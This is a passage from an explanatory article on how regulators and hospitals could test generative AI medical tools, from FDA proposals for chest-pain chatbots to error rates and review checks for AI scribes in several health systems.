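A better check is to give the grader replies already known to be dangerous. If it flagged all of 300 varied examples, the hospital could conclude that it misses at most about 1% of failures like those. The grader could then wrongly flag 5% of safe replies and still be useful, because pharmacists would read about 500 replies instead of 10,000. Even a grader from another company may make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

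### Licensing software like a doctor

The plan draws on how doctors qualify. Benchmarks correspond to exams, clinical confirmation to supervised practice, and monitoring to later reassessment. For this idea, the FDA cites Patel and Blumenthal (2026), a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), and Freyer and colleagues (2025). *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare*, a 2024 opinion piece in Harvard Business Review, explained the appeal of such an approach. The FDA normally asks makers to prove that a product works for very specific clinical purposes, which a general-purpose language model doesn't have.

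When a person passes an exam, the result can be evidence of many abilities the exam didn't test. Someone who passes a cardiology exam has usually also examined patients, can tell when one looks gravely ill, and won't advise a man to stay at home because he wrote that his chest pain was "tight" instead of "crushing". People acquire these abilities together, over years of study and work. Licensing boards rely on this, but they still require supervised practice.

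A language model may have one ability but lack a related one that any human expert would have. ChatGPT Health recognized strokes but usually under-triaged a severe asthma attack, and leading models answered questions about medical images they could not see. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which helps in ranking them but doesn't guarantee that a particular high-scoring model has no such gaps.

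Testing ten abilities separately is a clear improvement on a single exam score, but the same gaps can appear within each ability. For example, stroke and asthma both come under "recognizing danger", and a device could recognize one but miss the other.

Chatbots also differ from doctors in scale. A doctor with a blind spot harms some of that doctor's patients, and colleagues with different blind spots may notice, whereas every copy of a chatbot has the same blind spot. A licensing board can also discipline a doctor, but it is less clear who should be held responsible for a chatbot's advice.

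### Less evidence before approval, more afterwards

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. The agency describes three ways makers could monitor a device: repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift, a gradual change in performance as patients, data or the model change.

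In November 2024, the consultancy Innolitics proposed to an FDA committee exchanging studies before approval for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before approval measures one version of a product, on one group of people, months before launch. Such a study can bankrupt a small company, and it can't reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. Monitoring covers the current version and the patients who use it. Innolitics sells both kinds of work, but its argument is still serious. Waymo's crash rate, for example, came from carrying passengers and could not have been measured by testing beforehand.

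But Innolitics also says that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. If so, the FDA would be giving up pre-approval evidence in exchange for monitoring it could have had regardless.

Monitoring also finds failures only after they have reached patients. Suppose reviewers read a random 1% of conversations and recognize every bad answer. On average, 100 bad answers will have gone out by the time they see one:

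1 / 0.01 = 100.

This holds whether the chatbot fails often or rarely, because a lower failure rate only spreads the same 100 failures over a longer time. Reading 10% of conversations cuts the number to ten. For chest pain, the hospital could do much better by reading every conversation in which the chatbot did not recommend emergency care and checking whether any of those patients arrived in an emergency department within two days. A company that sells directly to the public may have no access to emergency department records, and it may never find out if someone follows the chatbot's advice and dies at home.

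Lenz is doubtful for a different reason. Earlier FDA guidance already let evidence gathered after approval fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use it that way. She also thinks the ideas for monitoring may need new legal powers, while those for testing before approval mostly fit existing procedures. If so, the FDA could relax its demands before approval now and later be unable to fully enforce the monitoring it was promised in return.

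The exchange is easier to defend if the number of patients grows with the evidence. If the upper limit on the rate of missed emergencies is 1%, the device would miss at most five a year at a hospital with 500 emergencies a year, and at most 1,000 a year across 200 such hospitals. The FDA could allow a device with that evidence into a few hospitals, decide in advance which results would stop its use, and allow wider use only after monitoring had lowered the limit. The think tank Paragon Health Institute (2025) argues for concentrating such surveillance on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of real harm, which would include a chatbot that assesses chest pain.

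### A therapy chatbot in the TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already trying a strong form of this exchange in its TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which lets companies collect data from real use without first getting authorization, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, uses generative AI to provide cognitive behavioral therapy by phone. FDA staff had warned in a background paper for a 2025 committee meeting that therapy chatbots bring new risks because they respond to each user individually, sometimes with no clinician overseeing them.

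Data from real use could show Limbic how many people finish the course, how often callers mention suicide, and whether the software passes those callers to a human. It would be harder to tell whether the therapy works, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would improve over the next two months without it. If 60% of callers got better, Limbic would need a similar group that didn't use the chatbot to know how much the chatbot had helped. It would also need to follow up with the people who hung up and never called again, since they may be the ones the therapy didn't help.

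The rate of rare harms would also remain uncertain. If a thousand users had no serious incidents, the true rate could still be as high as one in 333. That isn't very reassuring for a service that treats depressed people, although many of them might otherwise spend months on a waiting list without therapy.

### When the underlying model changes

A monitoring plan also has to catch unannounced updates to a model that the maker rents from another company. The FDA asks how makers should detect these updates and which ones should need its approval. The requirements it is considering range from a note in the maker's quality records to authorization before the update takes effect. Plans agreed in advance, like the one for UpDoc, could cover some updates.

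In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a fixed test every night would be enough. The answer depends on how bad the change is. Suppose the hospital tests the system on 1,000 chest-pain emergencies each night. If an update raises the share missed from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the number missed each night rises from about one to about ten, and somebody will notice the next morning. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is also tenfold, but more than a third of nights will still show no misses, so the hospital might need about a week to be confident that something had changed. A fixed test can also miss a change that affects only questions outside it.

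A simpler way to prevent surprises would be a contract in which the model's supplier agrees to keep a named version available and to give notice before replacing it, so that the device maker has time to repeat its tests. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a further proposal, a voluntary "master file". A model developer would give the FDA confidential details of its model, and device makers could refer to the file in their applications. The file might include known failures in health care and a commitment to announce updates. The FDA admits that developers have limited reason to disclose this information. A large hospital system or device maker could probably get more of it by refusing to buy from suppliers that withhold it.

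### What commenters told the FDA

The docket closed on October 19 with more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The comments conflicted, and one of the main disputes was over responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of their devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That is reasonable for the model itself, but a maker can't see everything that happens in a hospital. A chatbot that is safe where a nurse answers within a minute might be unsafe where nobody does.

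The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency". The business group, whose members include device makers and model developers, would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when to escalate. This fits the evidence that a model can do well on one task and badly on a related one. The two sides may not differ much in practice, since several of the FDA's ten elements already describe tasks like these. A list of tasks also can't cover everything an open-ended chatbot might be asked to do.

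The Chamber also wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on the two axes. It warns against sharp boundaries, which could tempt makers to design products that fall just inside a lighter category. Both points are good, but its objection to ranking tools for patients higher is weaker, at least for chest pain. The Chamber argues that the ranking should depend on whether adequate safeguards stand between the output and the clinical decision. A patient who reads "stay at home" and follows that advice has no such safeguard, so the Chamber's own test would put the chatbot near the top.

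The disagreement over whether the FDA needs new rules at all is older. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, after the 2024 committee meeting, the device makers' association AdvaMed considered the agency's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated approval routes. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the hospitals' association has separately asked the FDA to change its harm-reporting system to capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms.

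*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) covered the comments on November 3, when the agency's policy was still at the planning stage. It could stay there for a while. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came years later. The FDA made individual decisions sooner, agreeing to the first plans for future changes in 2020. The first real standard for generative devices may likewise come from the first one the FDA approves.

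### Britain's AI Airlock

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has taken a more experimental approach. In 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies, regulators and the health service work through a product's difficulties together before the rules are final. Taking part does not mean that a product is approved. The pilot included a tool that answers clinicians' questions from medical guidelines and another that drafts summaries of radiology reports.

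One exercise dealt with fabricated output, often called hallucination. Working through this problem on real products is useful because even counting fabrications is difficult. Suppose a report describes a small lung nodule, with no earlier scan for comparison, and the draft summary calls it "a small, stable nodule". The model invented the word "stable", which could lead a doctor to cancel a follow-up scan. An invented statement that the appendix is normal would be a longer fabrication but would probably do no harm. A count of fabrications would give both errors the same weight, and it would miss a summary that left out the nodule.

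The MHRA can learn about such details before it writes rules, whereas the FDA has asked hundreds of outsiders to comment on a general plan. But the MHRA can't learn from a handful of volunteers how often fabrication happens across all products, and companies that expect to do badly are unlikely to volunteer.

### European device and AI law

The European Union already has a binding device regulation, which classifies software by how much harm could result from decisions based on the information it provides. The chest-pain chatbot would probably fall into one of the two highest-risk classes out of four. An independent assessor, called a notified body, would have to certify it, and the maker would need clinical evidence before launch and a plan to keep collecting evidence afterwards.

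The EU's AI Act adds requirements for devices that a notified body must assess. They cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and an "appropriate level of accuracy". As adopted in 2024, the law applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028, and the next month it proposed leaving most of these requirements to device law. On either timetable, a maker launching a chatbot in late 2026 must satisfy only the device regulation on these points.

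The EU goes further than the FDA on underlying models. Since August 2025, a company that releases a new general-purpose model in Europe has had to give technical documentation to firms that build products on it, with an exception for some open models. The FDA's master file would be voluntary. But the European documents need not cover medical failures in detail, so a device maker would still have to find those by testing.

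### The missing numbers

The FDA's paper, the Airlock and European law do not give an acceptable error rate for a medical chatbot or a minimum number of test cases. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each position on its two axes would require, or how those positions relate to its existing device classes. Lenz argues that a pass mark should come from a device's design requirements, and that the FDA offers no method for writing those requirements when the outputs vary. She thinks the question of how to write them should come before any discussion of risk categories.

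A regulator has good reason not to set one pass mark for every device, since an error rate acceptable for poison ivy would be too high for heart attacks. But it can require each maker to propose its own pass marks and defend them before testing starts, much as the FDA agreed pass marks for IDx-DR in advance.

For the chest-pain chatbot, the maker might have to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, and keep needless trips below an agreed share. Testing the miss rate would take 299 independent emergencies with no misses, or 473 with one miss. Testing it separately for five groups of patients would take about 1,500 emergencies with no misses. A hospital that sees 500 such emergencies a year would need three years to collect that many, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the model.

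## AI scribes: what a hospital must establish itself

Unlike a chatbot that assesses chest pain, an AI scribe often doesn't have to satisfy a regulator before clinicians can use it. The scribe uses the microphone on a phone or computer to turn the speech in a consultation into text, then uses an LLM to draft the medical note. The clinician then reads, corrects and signs the draft.

Since 2016, US law has excluded most administrative and record-keeping software from its definition of a medical device, and companies generally sell scribes as record-keeping software. The argument for exempting scribes is that they only write down what people said, and a clinician checks the notes. England is somewhat stricter. In April 2025 its health service told hospitals to use only scribes registered with the device regulator as Class I devices, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial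 Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). But Class I is the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers generally declare for themselves that their Class I devices meet the rules, so registration doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has compared the notes with what patients said. In both countries, the hospital that buys the scribe largely decides what evidence is enough.

Errors in notes matter because other clinicians act on the notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, give examples from a pilot at UC Davis Health in California. One draft wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes. Another included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, though the doctor had not proposed this.

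### How Kaiser Permanente checked its scribe

Kaiser Permanente, one of the largest US health systems, has made a scribe available to more than 24,000 physicians in eight states and Washington, D.C. The scribe maker Abridge expects to handle more than 100 million conversations this year for 300 health systems. In September it won a place on a $775.7 million contract to supply the Department of Veterans Affairs (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*).

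Kaiser tested its scribe for ten weeks in early 2024, with more than 1,000 physicians and 63,000 visits. Greene's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes the checks. Physicians could rate each draft out of five stars, and they rated drafts from 14% of visits, or about 8,800. They gave four or five stars to 78% of these drafts and one or two stars to 7%. They also filled in 1,252 longer questionnaires, with an average score of 4.35 out of 5. Two staff members read more than 3,600 written comments.

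The comments revealed faults, such as missing information and confusion when several people spoke, and the vendor fixed problems quickly. But a well-written draft with the wrong dose could still get five stars if the physician missed the error, and 86% of visits got no rating. One of Kaiser's medical directors said the organization had found "no evidence of harm", but these checks could reveal harm only if a physician noticed something and reported it. Some of Kaiser's mental health professionals want more safeguards, according to CapRadio's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026).

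### Trials that measured time better than errors

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial at UCLA that randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Nabla reduced the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, while the 1.7% reduction with DAX could easily be due to chance.

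The time saved was small in absolute terms. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians with Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, while the control group cut theirs by 18 seconds without a scribe, a difference of 23 seconds. Physicians used Nabla in only 30% of visits, so if the whole saving came from those visits, it was nearly 80 seconds each. Kaiser Permanente in Northern California counted nearly 16,000 hours saved over 2.5 million uses, or about 23 seconds per use.

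A second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, started groups of clinicians on Abridge's scribe at three different times, 66 clinicians in all, and compared those using it with those still waiting. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports a saving of 30 minutes a day. When the researchers left out the most extreme 0.5% of observations, the saving was about 20 minutes per eight-hour day.

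UCLA physicians with a scribe also reported less burnout, scoring about 7% better than the control group. Clinicians in both trials knew when they had a scribe, so some of the improvement may reflect their hopes for it. Still, most clinicians the Wisconsin team interviewed said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if the hospital took the scribe away.

Neither trial gives a usable error rate. Lukac and colleagues asked physicians how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, and the answers averaged 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale, or "occasionally". A physician might choose that answer whether such errors appeared in one note in 20 or one in 200. Physicians also can't report the errors they overlooked, which end up in the record.

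The Wisconsin team scored 7,966 notes, apparently with another LLM as the judge, and the average for accuracy was 4.44 out of 5. That average could include a small share of dangerously inaccurate notes. If 95% of the notes averaged 4.62 and the other 5% got the lowest score of 1, the overall average would also be 4.44.

### When people checked the drafts

UC Davis came closer to counting errors. Its physicians checked 356 of the 7,545 drafts from a two-month pilot, usually within hours of the visit, and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Of the drafts they checked, 18% omitted something the physician would have included, and 11.5% contained made-up information. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that could cause serious harm. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 8%.

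These physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and they judged drafts of their own visits from memory. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration avoided both problems by using recordings of five simulated visits. UW Medicine reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing which ones the AI had written. The human notes scored higher in every case. The largest gap The Hospitalist reports was in the back pain case, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3. The recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one both people wore masks.

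A clinician who writes up a recording for a study probably takes more care than one who has patients waiting. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from real appointments. The scribe's notes scored higher overall, with 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians' own notes. They were more thorough and better organized but slightly less accurate. A thorough, well-organized note is more useful to the next doctor, who may also be more likely to believe a wrong detail in it.

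### Ontario's test with two recordings

In Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, evaluated scribes on behalf of doctors and clinics. It sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes that the vendors sent back. The agency approved 20 vendors. In May 2026 the province's auditor general published what the evaluators had found in those vendors' notes:

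- 12 systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed;
- nine invented information, such as "no masses found", or added steps such as blood tests that nobody had mentioned;
- 17 missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one recording.

The invented blood tests weaken the argument that a scribe only records what people say. If an invented test gets into the treatment plan, the scribe has in effect made a medical recommendation.

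Every system heard the same two recordings, so a single drug name that was hard to hear could explain most of the 12 failures. The results therefore do not mean that scribes get 60% of drugs wrong. The tests took place before April 2025, and the products have probably changed since then.

Two recordings were far too few for choosing safe products, though. A scribe that makes a serious error in one visit in 20 would have about a 90% chance of making none in two recordings. Vendors also produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but nobody could tell whether a vendor had run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

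Accuracy made up only 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario made up 30%. A vendor needed 371 of the 530 points for approval and could get zero for accuracy. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 of the 20 points for accuracy, so it would still have passed with 393 without those 12 points.

Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but would not give accuracy more weight, because it considers the combined weight of its mandatory and scored requirements appropriate. A minimum score would fix most of the problem if the test is long enough. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), doctors who use scribes argue that the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified statements was a more important finding than the invented details. The two problems are related, because an agency that accepts a vendor's word on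 security may also accept it on accuracy.

### Does the doctor who signs catch the errors?

CP24 (2026) reports that the auditor general, Shelley Spence, noticed her doctor using a scribe and asked the practice to check the notes. Most researchers who study scribes also advise clinicians to check them. The safety of using scribes depends on how often clinicians catch serious errors when they review drafts, but none of the studies above reports that rate.

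Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 notes a week, and 5.3% of drafts contain serious errors, as at UC Davis. The table shows how many notes with serious errors would enter the record at different levels of vigilance in reviewing drafts.

| Share of serious errors that clinicians correct | Bad notes entering the record each week |
|---|---|
| None | 530 |
| 42% | 310 |
| 81% | 100 |
| 90% | 53 |
| 99% | 5 |

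The 42% comes from Penda's clinics in Kenya, where officers kept potentially harmful advice from an early version of AI Consult entirely out of their notes in 48 of 115 visits. Checking a record of one's own conversation is a different task from reviewing advice, and clinicians may well do better at it, but a hospital that assumes 99% has no evidence for that figure.

At UC Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 15% of drafts untouched. Neither number measures how many errors they caught. Leaving some drafts alone was reasonable, since about two-thirds of those in the quality check had no reported faults. A physician can also rewrite half a note for style and still miss a wrong dose. The differences between physicians are more worrying. One changed 2% of the words on average and another changed 69%, although both used the same scribe.

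Some errors are easier for a clinician to catch than others. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned the heart drug nebivolol into a Dutch phrase meaning "patient reports no fun", which a clinician would easily notice before signing the note. The same scribe wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient talked about past cancer treatment. That error is more dangerous because it sounds like something a doctor would write.

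Omissions are even harder to catch, because the clinician has to remember what is missing, perhaps at the end of a long day. Abridge's software links statements in the note to the source conversation, which should help a clinician check an invented detail. It helps less with omissions, because there is no statement to click.

Some errors are invisible even to a careful reviewer. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter mistakes into the notes of simulated visits. In the ten cases where the interpreter misreported the patient's words, one scribe repeated eight of the mistakes and the other repeated all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language has heard the same mistake and has no reason to correct the note.

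Scribes are usually judged by how much time they save, which also discourages careful review. A physician who stops reading drafts will spend less time on each note, and this will count as a benefit in a trial that measures time. Ontario's auditor wants scribes to require doctors to confirm that they have checked each note. That would make it clearer who is responsible, but a busy doctor could still confirm a note without reading it.

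A hospital can measure the catch rate directly by giving clinicians draft notes from simulated visits, with errors planted in them, and counting how many of the errors they correct. If they corrected 45 of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 90%, with a plausible range of roughly 78% to 97%.

### Testing a scribe before and after launch

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on using AI. It asks hospitals to put somebody in charge of AI tools, assess their risks, monitor them in use and report safety problems confidentially. A hospital still has to turn this guidance into a test of its own scribe.

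A hospital should first decide which visits the scribe will cover and identify what could go wrong in them. Recording the wrong drug and omitting a mention of suicidal thoughts are obvious hazards. Attributing information to the wrong person is easier to overlook. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) quote a clinician whose scribe recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own.

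The hospital should next test the scribe on its own visits. Few hospitals record consultations, so it would have to ask some patients for permission to record them. The recordings should include interpreters, noisy rooms and relatives who interrupt. Simulated visits can cover rare cases but tend to be too tidy. In the study by Shah and colleagues, who work mainly for the scribe's maker and its partners, clinicians recognized 86% of the artificial conversations as artificial, partly because the speakers never talked over each other. Before seeing any drafts, clinicians should list the facts that the note for each recording must contain. Hospital staff should then run the scribe themselves, several times per recording.

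Shadow deployment, one of the FDA's suggested forms of clinical confirmation, can come next. It suits a scribe better than a chatbot, because a scribe doesn't need to ask the patient anything. Clinicians write their own notes as usual, which gives the hospital a partial reference for checking the scribe's drafts. If the drug in a draft differs from the one on the prescription, a simple program can flag the mismatch.

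The hospital then runs a pilot in which clinicians use the drafts and a second person checks every signed note against the recording. The pilots at Kaiser and UC Davis relied instead on the clinicians' own judgment, and UC Davis physicians completed only 356 of the roughly 620 checks requested. Reviewers can compare a note with a recording without seeing inside the model, although *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, which describes a medical group whose clinicians also audited their own notes, argues that independent validation is difficult because the models are proprietary. The main obstacle is that the recording may no longer exist. Kaiser doesn't keep the audio, for good privacy reasons, so a hospital that wants an independent check must keep some recordings until the reviewers have finished.

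If a hospital checks 300 signed notes and finds no serious errors, the zero-failure bound still allows a serious error rate of up to 1%. At 10,000 notes a week, that is up to 100 notes with a serious error every week. To lower that limit to ten a week, the hospital would need to check 3,000 notes and find no serious errors.

Even a fairly good arrangement would probably fail the smaller test. If 5.3% of drafts have a serious error and clinicians correct 90% of them, about 0.53% of signed notes are bad, and the chance that 300 contain none is

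(1 − 0.0053)^300 ≈ 20%.

The hospital should therefore decide beforehand how many errors it will accept and enlarge the sample accordingly. It should also check a similar number of notes that clinicians wrote without a scribe. If 2% of those contain a serious error, a scribe that lowers the rate to 1% is an improvement.

After launch, the vendor can change the scribe at any time. Afshar and Baumann warn that a hospital has no guarantee that a scribe works the same way in week 15 as in week 2, and may get no notice of an update. An update can have a large effect. In tests by Shah and colleagues, the median note met about 83% of clinicians' criteria before an update to the underlying models and 95% after it. A later update could make the notes worse.

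By checking 100 signed notes a week, reviewers would quickly notice a jump in serious errors from 0.5% to 5%, because they would find about five a week. A rise from 0.5% to 1% would add 50 bad notes a week, but the hospital would have to sample roughly 2,000 notes, over 20 weeks, to be fairly sure of it. The Wisconsin team instead checks for sudden changes in how clinicians use the scribe and how long notes take. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how much clinicians edit. These measures are easy to track because the software already collects the data, but a fall in editing could mean either that the drafts are better or that clinicians are reading them less carefully, and the hospital could only tell which by comparing notes with recordings.

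### A fragment of a safety case

England requires hospitals to write down this kind of reasoning. Its standard DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 to organizations that deploy it. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) summarizes their requirements: a log of hazards and the controls for each, a safety case arguing that the remaining risks are acceptable, and monitoring after launch.

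The following fragment is for an imaginary hospital that wants to show that at most 1% of its signed notes contain a serious error.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of signed notes have a serious error | Reviewers compared 300 with recordings and found none | The 300 visits resemble the rest, including those with interpreters |
| Wrong drugs don't stay in the note | A program compares each drug with the day's prescriptions | The drug needs a prescription, unlike the ibuprofen a patient buys |
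| Clinicians correct most serious errors | They corrected 45 of 50 planted errors | They read as carefully after a year as they did in the pilot |
| The scribe is still the one that the hospital tested | The contract requires notice of updates | The vendor knows when its own model supplier changes something |

The last column lists what the hospital should watch. If the hospital starts using the scribe in a clinic where half the patients need an interpreter, the first assumption fails, and the hospital has to check more notes before relying on the 1%. Without the written assumption, it might copy the settings to the new clinic without doing that check.

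Gigiu argues that the English standards fit AI badly because they were written for software that always gives the same output for the same input, and proposes adding evidence from techniques that try to explain a model's reasoning. For a scribe, such evidence seems less useful than checking more notes. A reviewer with the recording can see that a note names the wrong drug without knowing why the model chose it, although an explanation might help the vendor fix the fault.

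### Hospitals that cannot do this alone

Large systems such as Kaiser have quality teams and safety officers, while a rural hospital or a small practice may have one person who looks after all its computers. Yet a clinic that produces 200 notes a week needs 300 clean notes to reach the 1% bound, the same number as a hospital that produces 10,000, even though a 1% rate at the clinic would mean only two bad notes a week.

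The simplest check, the form that UC Davis physicians filled in, took a median of 38 seconds, so 300 forms would take a little over three hours, plus the time to read the drafts. Checking against a recording or transcript is much slower. Clinicians in the study by Shah and colleagues took about 18 minutes to review each case and write down what a good note should contain. At that rate, 300 cases would take 90 hours. The full set of 823 cases took 919 hours, or about $92,000 at the $100 an hour that the study's figures imply. Running the tests cost another $3,600 for each new version.

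Researchers and the Coalition for Health AI have proposed shared laboratories that would test a product once for many hospitals. Sharing makes sense for the expensive part of testing, a library of difficult recordings, because every hospital can use the same one. Hospitals would still need some local checks. The Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy varied widely between hospitals, and a scribe's accuracy probably depends on local accents, specialties and how carefully clinicians read the drafts. A small clinic could rely on the laboratory's tests of the drafts and check a few dozen signed notes itself to catch large, obvious problems.

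Ontario's purchasing scheme was already a shared test of this kind, but it gave the clinics that relied on it evidence from only two recordings. A shared laboratory would need to publish its methods, the number of cases and the results for each product, so that buyers could judge the test as well as the scribe. The Veterans Health Administration's comparison of 11 scribes would have been a good start, but it did not name the vendors, so a small hospital cannot use the results to choose a scribe.
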